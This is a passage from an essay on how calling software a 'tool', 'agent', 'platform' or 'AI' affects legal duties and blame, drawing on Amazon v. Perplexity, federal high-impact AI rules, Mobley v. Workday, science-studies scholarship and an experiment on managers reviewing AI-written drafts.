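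Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing in a filing summarised by MLex (2026) that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents and should be able to set the terms on which agents enter. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, partly because it does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon compares such products to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

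Comet may keep shopping on Amazon for now, and the lower court still has to address the contract claims. Those claims may be a better test of the duty to identify an agent, because Amazon's conditions of use expressly state that duty, which the hacking law does not mention.

### Who stands behind the agent

Defenders of "tool" would still object that the word "agent" encourages people to blame the machine. When the screener rejects a good nurse, the hospital can say the agent got it wrong. The worry is reasonable, though whether people shift blame this way is a question for experiments.

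Supporters reply that an agent, properly understood, always acts for somebody, so every AI agent should have a responsible principal, a person or organisation that answers for what it does. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that recognising a system's agency does not absolve people of responsibility for the harm it causes. On this view, the hospital's excuse fails for the same reason as Air Canada's, and the word "agent" even helps, because it leads people to ask whose agent the system is. The reply is persuasive where rules require a principal. Without such a rule, a company can benefit from the impression that its system acts independently, and never name anyone who answers for it.

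The principal is also not always obvious. In Comet's case, the shopper gives the order, but Perplexity's servers choose the steps. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points to the shopper, on the basic principle that principals are liable for their agents' conduct, and notes that Amazon initially suspended customers' accounts before changing its mind. The appeals court's "tool" reasoning also points to the shopper. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks what this means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead.

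Shoppers are poorly placed to carry this responsibility. They can tell the Assistant what to buy, but they did not decide how Comet identifies itself to Amazon, and most have probably never heard of a user-agent string. Making them the only principal would turn them into one of Elish's crumple zones. A fairer rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The shopper would answer for the order, and Perplexity for how the Assistant identifies itself and handles passwords. In the screener case, the hospital would answer for the minimum score and the five-day delay, and the vendor for a stop button that fails to stop the letters.

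## The view that rules should follow what a system does, whatever it is called

According to Amazon, Perplexity disowned the word "agentic" for its Comet browser once the word brought obligations. Such a change costs a company almost nothing. Governments can also change labels. A presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition unchanged. People who favour function-based rules conclude that a duty should depend on what a system does, how people use it or whom it affects.

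If a law covers any software that rejects job applicants before a person has read their files, the vendor of a résumé screener gains nothing by calling it a tool. The vendor could avoid the law by removing the automatic rejection letters, but that would serve the law's purpose, since applicants would no longer receive rejections that no person had reviewed. A rule that applies only to "agents" puts candid vendors at a disadvantage. If two companies sell nearly identical screeners, the one that admits its product acts alone has to pay for testing and monitoring, while the one that calls its product an "assistant" does not.

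### Technology-neutral rules

Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral if it states a duty or a prohibition without tying it to a particular technology. Under American age discrimination law, for example, a hospital may not refuse to hire nurses because they are over 40, whether a recruiter, a spreadsheet or a trained model does the sorting. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, expressed the same idea when it stated that using new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but those obligations came from older laws and remained in force.

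A function-based definition of AI is less general because it singles out AI for special treatment. Lawmakers need such a definition when they want duties that a general law does not contain, such as testing a model on past applications before installing it. They have written such definitions for hiring software, medical software and companion chatbots. The drawback is that they must decide which software to leave out.

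### A definition of AI, clause by clause

In 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), part of a January 2021 law that set up a national AI initiative, Congress defined artificial intelligence by what a system does. The system must be "machine-based", which excludes a recruiter with a checklist. People must have set its objectives, as a recruiter does by entering the requirements for a nursing vacancy. It must also be able to make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A vendor might call software that predicts a tool, software that recommends an assistant and software that decides an agent, but the word "or" means that any one of these outputs is enough.

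The next sentence of the definition joins three steps with "and". Such systems use input from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate "options for information or action". The screener would fit if it had learned from past applications which nurses the hospital tends to hire, and ranked new applicants accordingly. A filter that only removes applicants without a licence probably would not, because it has no model to make inferences from. The weakest word is "perceive", which Congress did not define and which Franklin and Graesser had already found loose enough to cover any program.

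Much of the American definition's wording matches a recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces that recommendation in a collection of AI definitions. On its own, the American definition imposes no duty on anyone who sells or buys a screener. It has practical force when another rule uses it, as Biden's order did, and sets obligations for some or all of the systems it covers.

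### High-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo by Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. It takes its definition of AI from a 2019 defence act rather than using the 2021 definition. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* entry shows that the act's definition mixes function with resemblance to humans and even mentions "an intelligent software agent". The memo adds that a system can count as AI however simple it is, and with or without human oversight, but not if it only follows rules that people wrote. A screener that awarded points by a fixed formula would therefore fall outside the memo, though the law on age discrimination would still apply to it.

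The memo sets a several-part test for whether the AI it covers is high-impact. The table applies each part to the résumé screener, assuming a federal veterans' hospital has installed it.

| Words in the test | What they require | The screener |
|---|---|---|
| "output" | Something the system produces | Scores, rankings and letters |
| "serves as a principal basis for" | The decision rests mainly on the output, though it may have other bases too | Yes, if letters go out unread; perhaps not, if an official studies every file |
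| "decisions or actions" | The agency decides or does something | It rejects an applicant |
| "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" | Any one of these effects | The applicant loses the chance of a job |
| A list of protected interests | For example civil rights, health and safety, or access to employment | Access to employment |

An agency with a high-impact use of AI must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, get an independent review of that assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. It must also train the operators, provide human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

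The memo lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including pre-employment screening. An official can set aside the presumption for a particular use by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why it does not meet the definition. The explanation usually concerns the words "principal basis". Vought wrote that human oversight does not determine whether a use meets the definition, but a footnote confirms that AI can be part of a decision without being a principal basis for it.

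In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Scott Kupor (2026), director of the government's personnel office, tried to clarify the phrase for hiring. He wrote that the test is "functional, not formal". If officials merely approve what the software produces, the use is high-impact even though a person signed off. If an official reads the application and justifies the decision from it, the use generally is not high-impact. By this standard, the screener's five-day delay would not count as a review.

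Kupor's standard is sensible but hard to follow in a busy office. An official who reads every application in full saves little time by using the screener, so it is tempting to record a review that did not happen. His memo is also meant to encourage AI adoption. It opens with the concern that agencies are losing efficiency by not adopting AI, and it includes model wording that officials can use to state that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

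### The systems that agencies ruled out

Federal agencies, excluding the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. They designated 445 of these as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

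Homeland Security ruled out a much larger share. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but ruled out, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The department ruled out most of the 46 because, it said, the AI played a supporting role. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, the most of any agency, and designated only two as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial site that rebuilt OMB's data. These figures show how much the designation depends on each agency's interpretation of the rule's wording. They don't prove that anyone misclassified a system, since some health agencies may use AI mostly for office work.

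The test's wording had also changed. The Biden administration's version was easier to meet because it covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had previously flagged as risky, 175 kept an equivalent designation and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the designation. A government can thus reduce what a functional rule covers by narrowing its test, without renaming any system.

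Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because AI often informs a person who then decides. She thought it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover minor uses, such as software that uses a model only to put applications in alphabetical order.

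In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates, a use close to that of the hypothetical screener. ICE labelled the use high-impact, so the trigger worked. But the tool went into use before the testing, impact assessment or independent review was finished. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that ICE had retired the tool by July. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. This is evidence of poor disclosure, but it doesn't prove that safeguards were missing, because agencies may have done work they didn't report.

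### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software depended on a different functional question, namely when a software company becomes an employer's legal agent. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

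Workday's defence was that it supplies software and its customers do the hiring. Discrimination law mainly regulates employers, but the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Workday could be covered if it acts as its customers' agent. "Agent" here is a legal term for Workday the company, and it does not matter whether Workday's software is an AI agent.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case go ahead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and the claims of intentional discrimination. It allowed claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers'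 Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) called the decision a landmark for software companies.

Lin reasoned that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform themselves, such as choosing which applicants to reject and which to interview. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated this function to it, and cited a rejection e-mail he received at 1:55 a.m., when a recruiter was unlikely to be at work. She wrote that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut discrimination law, because employers could delegate discriminatory programs to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse (quoted in O'Hagan's *Can AI Discriminate?*).

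Workday objected that this would make any company an agent if employers used its software in hiring. Lin contrasted Workday's software with spreadsheets and e-mail, which employers also use in hiring but which don't recommend one applicant and reject another. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, did more than mechanically apply the employer's criteria. By this distinction, a company doesn't become an agent by supplying the spreadsheet that a recruiter filters for nursing licences, but it probably does by supplying the résumé screener, because that software works out who reaches the minimum score the recruiter sets.

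The ruling came early in the case, when a court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief supporting the claims (Seyfarth Shaw, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California's discrimination law continue, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). On 6 July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case timeline).

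Workday now disputes what its software did for each applicant. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The disputed features are Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits; and Fetch, which finds past applicants. Two companies built them, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday argues that there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 applicants, and that a court would have to decide job by job whether it acted as an agent.

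That argument points to a real drawback of functional tests. A system's function, unlike its label, can change with each customer's settings, so a rule based on function may require a separate inquiry for each employer. Workday says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If so, a rejection is weaker evidence that the software was responsible. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated or that it was in fact an employer's agent.

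### Who describes the function

The vendor or the buyer usually knows most about what a system does, and both may have reasons to play it down. Homeland Security uses a product from the software company Palantir called Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, which helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department decided that the product was not high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data", FedScoop reported. That description may be accurate, but an address could help an officer find someone to deport. Even if a rule ignores labels like "assistant", a vendor may still avoid it by saying that the product merely summarises, sorts or searches.

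Before the phrase "principal basis" came into use, Homeland Security had classified some AI uses under the Biden rules as not affecting rights because a person reviewed the output. Just Security objected that the output could still be used in an investigation or prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated results.

Defenders of functional rules reply that courts and auditors can check how a system is described. A court can order a company to hand over documents and data, question its engineers, and compare what the software did with what the company promised in its sales brochure. Mobley's case reached that stage with little more than a pattern of rejections and the time on an e-mail. When GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, examined agencies' AI inventories for 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20. Two inventories included systems that the agencies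 later decided were not AI.

The reply is stronger for courts than for the federal inventory. A rejected applicant can sue under discrimination law, but Vought's memo creates no rights for the public, so nobody can use it to sue an agency for misjudging whether a system's output is a principal basis for a decision. The chief AI officer who can overturn such a judgement works for the same agency. Agencies sometimes correct themselves, as when the Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening system called Answer Engine as high-impact in July 2026. Litigation is slow, however. More than three years after Mobley sued, he and Workday still disagree about whether the software scored most of the people who joined him.

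Courts and auditors also depend on records. Workday says the data exchanged in the case does not include applicants' ages, which makes an age claim hard to test. For federal hiring, Kupor wants the file to show which parts of an application justified a decision, so that a reviewer can check whether an official did more than copy the software's reasons. FedScoop reported that when Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity system for travellers in July 2026, it gave no justification and erased the entries describing the system's safeguards.

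## The view from science studies that institutions settle labels through contests over authority

Under a rule based on function, someone still has to decide what a system does, and the people who decide often have a stake in the answer. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, judged that a Palantir product produced only address data, and it also wanted to use the product. Scholars in science studies think institutions settle most categories in this way. They argue that institutions build forms, budgets and jurisdictions around categories such as "tool" and "agent", so these categories are neither neutral descriptions nor mere wording.

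Suppose the hospital sets up a register of AI agents, with a review committee, a budget and a new box on the purchasing form. The vendor of the résumé screener now has a reason to keep its product off the register. The committee may want it listed, since a longer register justifies a larger budget, and the IT department may want to keep reviewing it as an office tool. The outcome will depend partly on what the screener does and partly on the standing of the people arguing. City councils and police departments have similar disputes over what counts as surveillance technology.

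### Scientists and their rivals

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, examined how scientists distinguish science from other activities when they need money, jobs or independence, whereas philosophers have long tried to define the difference themselves. He used the term boundary-work for the way scientists pick out certain characteristics of science so that it compares well with whatever stands in their way.

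One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public support for research. The clergy were one obstacle. The government asked them to lead national prayers against cattle plague and cholera, and Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for a single hospital to see whether its death rate changed. He described science as practical and based on observable facts when he argued against the clergy. Engineers and mechanics were another obstacle, because many people believed they had built the steam engine and the telegraph without much help from scientists. Tyndall responded by describing science as theoretical and worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty, since science is both practical and theoretical and Tyndall could truthfully stress whichever side suited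 the occasion.

A case from 1982 is closer to the disputes over AI. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American research, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel answered that the government should leave universities alone because they produce basic knowledge, not instructions for building weapons. The panel also wrote that America's technological lead depended on university science, and hinted that the government was not funding it properly. Gieryn points out that these claims are compatible, since basic knowledge can become useful technology over time. But the panel emphasized the difference between science and technology when it wanted independence, and played it down when it wanted support. Workday similarly sells a Recruiting Agent while telling a court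 that it is a software vendor and made none of the disputed decisions. Both descriptions may be accurate, as the panel's were.

People also fight over a category because it can settle in advance what counts as a solution. Entman wrote that a frame typically includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. During the cold war, American news reports often treated a foreign civil war as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. If the screener turns away good nurses, people who call it a tool will probably blame a careless recruiter and suggest training, while those who call it an agent will suggest tighter permissions and better logs.

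Neither group is likely to ask whether the hospital should automate rejections at all. Entman describes a similar omission in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War. American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and by unspoken agreement hardly anyone argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News organisations did not consider calls for negotiation newsworthy, so the idea won few supporters and leaders felt no pressure to discuss it. Entman calls the frame in a news report "the imprint of power" because it shows who competed to control the story.

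### What grows around a category

Winning such an argument matters more once an organisation has written the category into its records. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", and that this is unavoidable. Nursing is one of their main examples. Bowker, Star and Spasser, in *Classifying Nursing Work*, explain that hospitals often included the cost of nursing in the room price and destroyed nurses' notes before any other records. Researchers in Iowa responded with a list of 336 nursing interventions, from epidural pain relief to "cough enhancement", so that hospital computer systems would have to record what nurses do.

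The list was useful to nurses because a hospital cannot reward work that its systems do not show. But it could also help managers pick out the "unskilled" parts of that work and give them to someone else, so the Iowa team deliberately left the smaller steps within each intervention vague. Some nurses objected for other reasons. William Cody, in an open letter, accused the team of making one school of thought the language of the whole profession.

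Bowker and colleagues also noticed that it is hard to show what a classification leaves out, because the records contain only what the classification has a place for. This is a serious problem for oversight. If the hospital's register has a column for the screener's recommendations but none for the letters it sends, an auditor reading the register will find nothing wrong with the screener.

A category does not have to be coherent to have such effects. In South Africa, two laws of 1950 required the state to classify everyone by race and used the result to decide where people could live and work. Bowker and Star quote a lawyer who concluded that the legislature was trying "to define the indefinable". Different laws could also classify the same person differently. The child of an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area and then have to leave home on receiving an identity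 card at sixteen. Disputes over software involve nothing like the cruelty of apartheid, but the case shows that a vague category can have precise consequences when officials enforce it.

The scientists Gieryn describes already knew what they wanted and chose a boundary to suit. Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, thinks the relationship is usually less one-sided. She uses "co-production" to mean that people's understanding of a thing and their ways of governing it develop together. In the Future Earth interview *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, she explained that her version of the idea is more about what a thing is, and how things ought to be, than about knowledge.

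For example, Jasanoff and Metzler (2018), in *Borderlands of Life*, compared how the United States, Britain and Germany treated embryos created by in vitro fertilisation over 25 years. The three countries reached different answers about what protection an embryo deserves and who should oversee it. Jasanoff and Metzler trace these differences to each country's idea of the state's responsibility for human life. In Britain, a government inquiry recommended that researchers keep embryos for no more than fourteen days, a limit based on the primitive streak, a structure that forms in the early embryo. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the key decision to a meeting on 9 November 1983.

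The streak is a biological fact, but nothing in biology requires research to stop when it appears. The inquiry needed a line that a laboratory could observe and a court could enforce. A rule that software becomes an "agent" once it acts without a person's approval would draw a similar line. Engineers could check whether a system had crossed it, but they could not determine whether approval is the right place to draw it, because that depends on who ought to answer for the result. Jasanoff has found that legal answers to biological controversies often contain unacknowledged assumptions about matters such as responsibility and ownership.

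### YouTube becomes a platform

When Google bought YouTube in October 2006, executives of both companies used the word "platform" in the announcement. YouTube had described itself as a website, a service, a forum and a community. Within a few months its press releases also called it a "distribution platform". *The politics of ‘platforms’* (Gillespie, 2010) examines what the company gained from the word.

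Gillespie sorted the dictionary's definitions of "platform" into four groups. A platform can be a raised surface to stand on, a basis for further achievement, a politician's programme, or a computer system on which other people run their software. YouTube's use of the word borrowed from all four but fitted none exactly. Such loose usage annoyed the software entrepreneur Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2007 that if something can't be programmed, it isn't a platform. Gillespie thought the word appealed because it had some definite meaning but was vague enough to please several audiences at once.

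| Audience | Wording used by YouTube or Google | What the audience could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | "the best platform for people to share their videos" | Anyone can speak, and no gatekeeper decides who is heard |
| Advertisers | "the YouTube marketing platform" | A way to reach customers and increase sales |
| Media companies | "this powerful distribution platform" | A new outlet for professional music and video |
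| Lawmakers | "an open platform for innovation, competition, and social discourse" (of the internet as a whole) | Something neutral that deserves protection |

These promises were hard to reconcile. YouTube depended almost entirely on advertising, but most advertisers did not want their names next to amateur videos. According to a report Gillespie cites, it placed advertisements with only 9 percent of the videos it streamed to American users. It therefore needed professional material from media companies, even though it presented itself to users as an alternative to them. Because the word "platform" suited both groups, YouTube did not have to say which it favoured.

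The word "platform" helped YouTube play down its role to lawmakers and courts. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an online service is not liable for its users' copyright violations if it distributes material neutrally and does not know of specific violations. Once it learns of a violation, it must make reasonable efforts to address it. YouTube claimed this protection. The media company Viacom sued, arguing that YouTube did not respond diligently enough to its complaints and profited from the videos that stayed up. In its court documents, Viacom avoided "platform" and usually called YouTube a "distributor".

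Telephone companies had similarly used the word "conduit" to avoid liability for what their customers said, but they also had to serve the whole public without discrimination. "Platform" suggested the same neutrality without that duty. But YouTube was not especially neutral. Gillespie (2015) later wrote in *Platforms Intervene* that platforms "pick and choose." YouTube announced that it would demote sexually suggestive videos in its lists of popular videos, and it gave copyright owners software to search for their material. Warner Music used that software to send thousands of removal notices in the winter of 2008–09, some of them to amateurs who had filmed themselves playing along to a record.

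It is much less clear how far the word itself limited YouTube's liability. Congress passed the copyright act in 1998, years before YouTube existed, and the protection depended on what a service did and knew rather than on what it called itself. Viacom's lawsuit was still undecided when Gillespie wrote, and he cautioned that the point was "not so much the word itself" as the position that YouTube was trying to establish. "Assistant" could be just as versatile for an AI company. A buyer may take it to mean that the software will do the work, while a regulator takes it to mean that a person still makes the decisions.

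### One thing called AI

Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing, however much they disagree about it. In passages quoted on Stephen Downes's website, she describes "AI" as a label for the currently dominant techniques for extracting statistical correlations from large amounts of data. The term seems to refer to something specific but has no clear definition, and she thinks this "strategic vagueness" serves the people who promote it. On her account, the more settled AI seems as an object, the easier it becomes to invest further in the techniques behind it.

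If Suchman is right, both sides in the quarrel over "tool" and "agent" wrongly assume that AI is one thing whose nature people could get right or wrong. Harari said that AI is an agent, and Margaryan replied that it is not. But the résumé screener includes a model that learned from past applications, a minimum score, a five-day timer, an e-mail account and a contract between the hospital and the vendor. Choosing one label for all of these is less useful than asking about each part, such as who selected the past applications and who decided that five days of silence counts as approval. The timer, which is the reason letters go out unread, is probably a few lines of ordinary code with no AI in it.

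Examining a system's parts separately has limits as a method of oversight. The parts of Perplexity's Comet are fairly unremarkable on their own, but together they let software shop in a customer's name. Legislators also need general terms. Researchers can count the federal government's uses of AI, and complain about gaps in the reporting, only because the government treated AI as one category and made agencies report on it. Suchman's argument is more useful to someone investigating a particular system than to someone drafting a law.

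### Telling labels from interests

A sceptic could accept all these case studies and still doubt that labels matter, because a powerful group may get both the label and the outcome it wants without one causing the other. In Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, anatomists argued that phrenology, the practice of judging character from bumps on the skull, was not a science. George Combe, its best-known advocate in the city, then failed to get a university chair in logic or to form a phrenological section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. But the anatomists belonged to the city's intellectual elite, and they might have kept Combe out even if phrenology had been called a science.

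To isolate the label's effect, a researcher would have to change the label while keeping the system and everyone's interests the same. Kahneman and Tversky did this when they described identical disease programmes in terms of lives saved or lives lost, though their participants had nothing to gain from either answer. Researchers could similarly send purchasing officers at many hospitals the same description of the screener, call it a "tool" in half the copies and an "agent" in the other half, and record which committee each officer chose. They could also get evidence from a government-wide renaming by comparing the renamed systems with similar ones that kept their names.

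Failed attempts to draw a boundary are also informative. Tyndall became scientific adviser to Britain's Board of Trade on lighthouses in 1866, and insisted that the subject needed more fundamental research. The board preferred the advice of its engineers, who already held senior positions, and he resigned in protest in 1882. The engineers' standing seems to have mattered more to the board than Tyndall's account of what science could offer.

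Two cases in Bowker and Star come closer to a natural experiment. Police in South Africa arrested a man known as D.L., who could not read, for removing pages from the passbook that black South Africans had to carry. He could not pay the fine, went to prison, and then could not find work because of his record. A friend later discovered that the printers had mistakenly left out pages 33 to 48 and bound in another set twice. Nobody had an interest in that error, so interests cannot explain the harm it did to him. The second case is the musician Vic Wilkinson, whose official racial category had changed five times by the time he was fifty. His wife had been classified as Asian, and when officials finally classified them both as "coloured", the couple and their children could legally live together. Wilkinson's case is less clear-cut, because some of the earlier changes followed his marriages and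 moves.

Both cases show that a document or category can change a person's life when police and courts act on it, but not that a different word for the same category would have made any difference. By analogy, putting the screener on a register of agents should change how the hospital treats it if the hospital's rules refer to the register. These studies cannot show whether the product's name makes a recruiter read applications more carefully.

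Gieryn accepts that interests guide which description people choose, but denies that interests alone explain why a description succeeds. People can only stress features that a thing plausibly has, and he notes that boundary-work sometimes fails. Jasanoff rejects the idea that knowledge is merely a by-product of interests. She offers co-production as a way of interpreting events, without predictive power, so it will not help a hospital decide whether changing a word on a form is worth the trouble. She writes that co-production "begs for illustration rather than proof". One illustration in her book is Charis Thompson's account of how the African elephant went from "endangered" to "manageable" as African countries came to share the position that they could both hunt and protect their elephants.

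Bowker and Star suggest a better reply, which is that a label can change the thing it describes. They write that once officials post a notice that a house is condemned, people feel free to wreck it. Similarly, a hospital that registers its screener as an agent might stop assigning recruiters to read the rankings, and the screener would then act alone more often. Labels can also create interests. The hospital's committee wants the screener on its register only because somebody invented a category of AI agents and gave the committee a budget to review them. It may therefore be impossible to tell, over several years, whether the interest or the label came first, but an experiment lasting a few weeks could still measure the word's effect by comparing two versions of a purchasing form.

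## Whether a label changes how carefully people check AI work and whom they blame

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave managers identical drafts full of errors and said the writer was an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. On average across all the managers, the label made almost no difference to how well they caught the errors. It did seem to matter for the minority whose companies already put AI agents on their organisation charts, and some accounts of the study have presented that result as if it applied to everyone.

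### One set of drafts, three authors

Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an AI agent with a standing role in an organisation. They imagine a finance department with an agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, asks for missing documents and can schedule routine payments, but it cannot release any money until a human manager signs off. The experiment is about people in that manager's position. Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the research institute of the consulting firm BCG.

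They first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in personnel and finance. Thirty-one percent said their company's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said the company lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. Companies don't seem to settle on one label. Among managers whose companies list agents on a chart, 76 percent said the company presents AI as a tool and 51 percent said a teammate, so many must have heard both.

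About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed a simple attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents: job descriptions for those in personnel, budgets for those in finance. The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three introductions. In one, the manager had used an AI tool to write the documents. In another, the documents came from ALEX-3, an AI employee under the manager's supervision. In the third, they came from Alex, a human employee.

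The introductions differed in more than the label. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier, reported directly to them and appeared on the department's chart. A sensible manager might check a new tool more closely than a system that has done the same job for six months, whatever the label. Companies do introduce AI employees with such details, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the word "employee" from the effects of the name, position and length of service.

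### How to score a manager's checking

Counting the errors that a manager catches isn't enough, because a manager who highlights every line will catch them all. The researchers used a measure called F1, which combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the errors that the manager caught. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. The formula is:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

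Suppose a hospital recruiter checks one night's rejection letters from the résumé screener, ten of which are mistakes. She flags five letters, four of them correctly. Her recall is 4/10, or 0.4, her precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and her F1 is 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53. If she misses one more mistake and flags only four letters, three of them correctly, her F1 drops to about 0.43. If a colleague flags fifty letters, including all ten mistakes, her recall is perfect but her precision is 0.2, so her F1 is only about 0.33.

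Managers who read about an AI tool scored 0.48 on average. Their flags were usually right (precision 0.70), but they missed more than half of the errors (recall 0.41), even though the "tool" label is supposed to keep people alert. This shortfall is much larger than any effect of the label itself.

### The average and the minority

The table gives the result for managers who read about an AI tool and, in brackets, how much it differed for managers who read about an AI employee.

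| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the company's chart | AI agents on the company's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 (−0.004) | 0.49 (+0.015) | 0.44 (−0.069) |
| Asked for further review when it could cost them | 46% (+3 points) | 45% (−3 points) | 50% (+22 points) |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% (−2 points) | 62% (+1 point) | 51% (−9 points) |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14% (+3 points) | 12% (+2 points) | 19% (+8 points) |

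Wiles and colleagues found only small differences across the whole sample, and no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than one time in twenty. The margin of error for accuracy runs from about four points worse to about three points better on a hundred-point scale, so a large average effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Some managers may also not have noticed the label. When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the drafts, about a quarter of the managers in the tool group gave the wrong answer.

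Among managers whose companies have AI agents on the org chart, accuracy fell about 16 percent, from 0.44 to about 0.37. Their recall, the share of errors they caught, fell from 37 percent to about 30 percent. But in the full sample, managers corrected drafts from Alex, the human employee, about as accurately as those from the AI tool.

Nearly every manager wanted another review when asking for one carried no penalty, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who said yes gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. In companies with AI agents on the organization chart, the share who said yes was 22 percentage points higher for the AI employee than for the AI tool. Some reports give this difference as 44 percent, which is the increase relative to the starting level of 50 percent.

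Wiles takes the extra requests as a sign that managers were passing the job on. "They're just kind of kicking it down the road," she told HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Another result in the draft makes this less clear. In companies with agents on the organisation chart, managers' decisions about asking for another review matched the quality of their own review about 17 percentage points more often under the AI employee label. Some managers may have realised that they had checked badly and sensibly asked for help. Or they may just have asked more often, which was usually the right decision because most people caught fewer than half of the errors. Either way, a second reviewer has to do work that the first was supposed to do.

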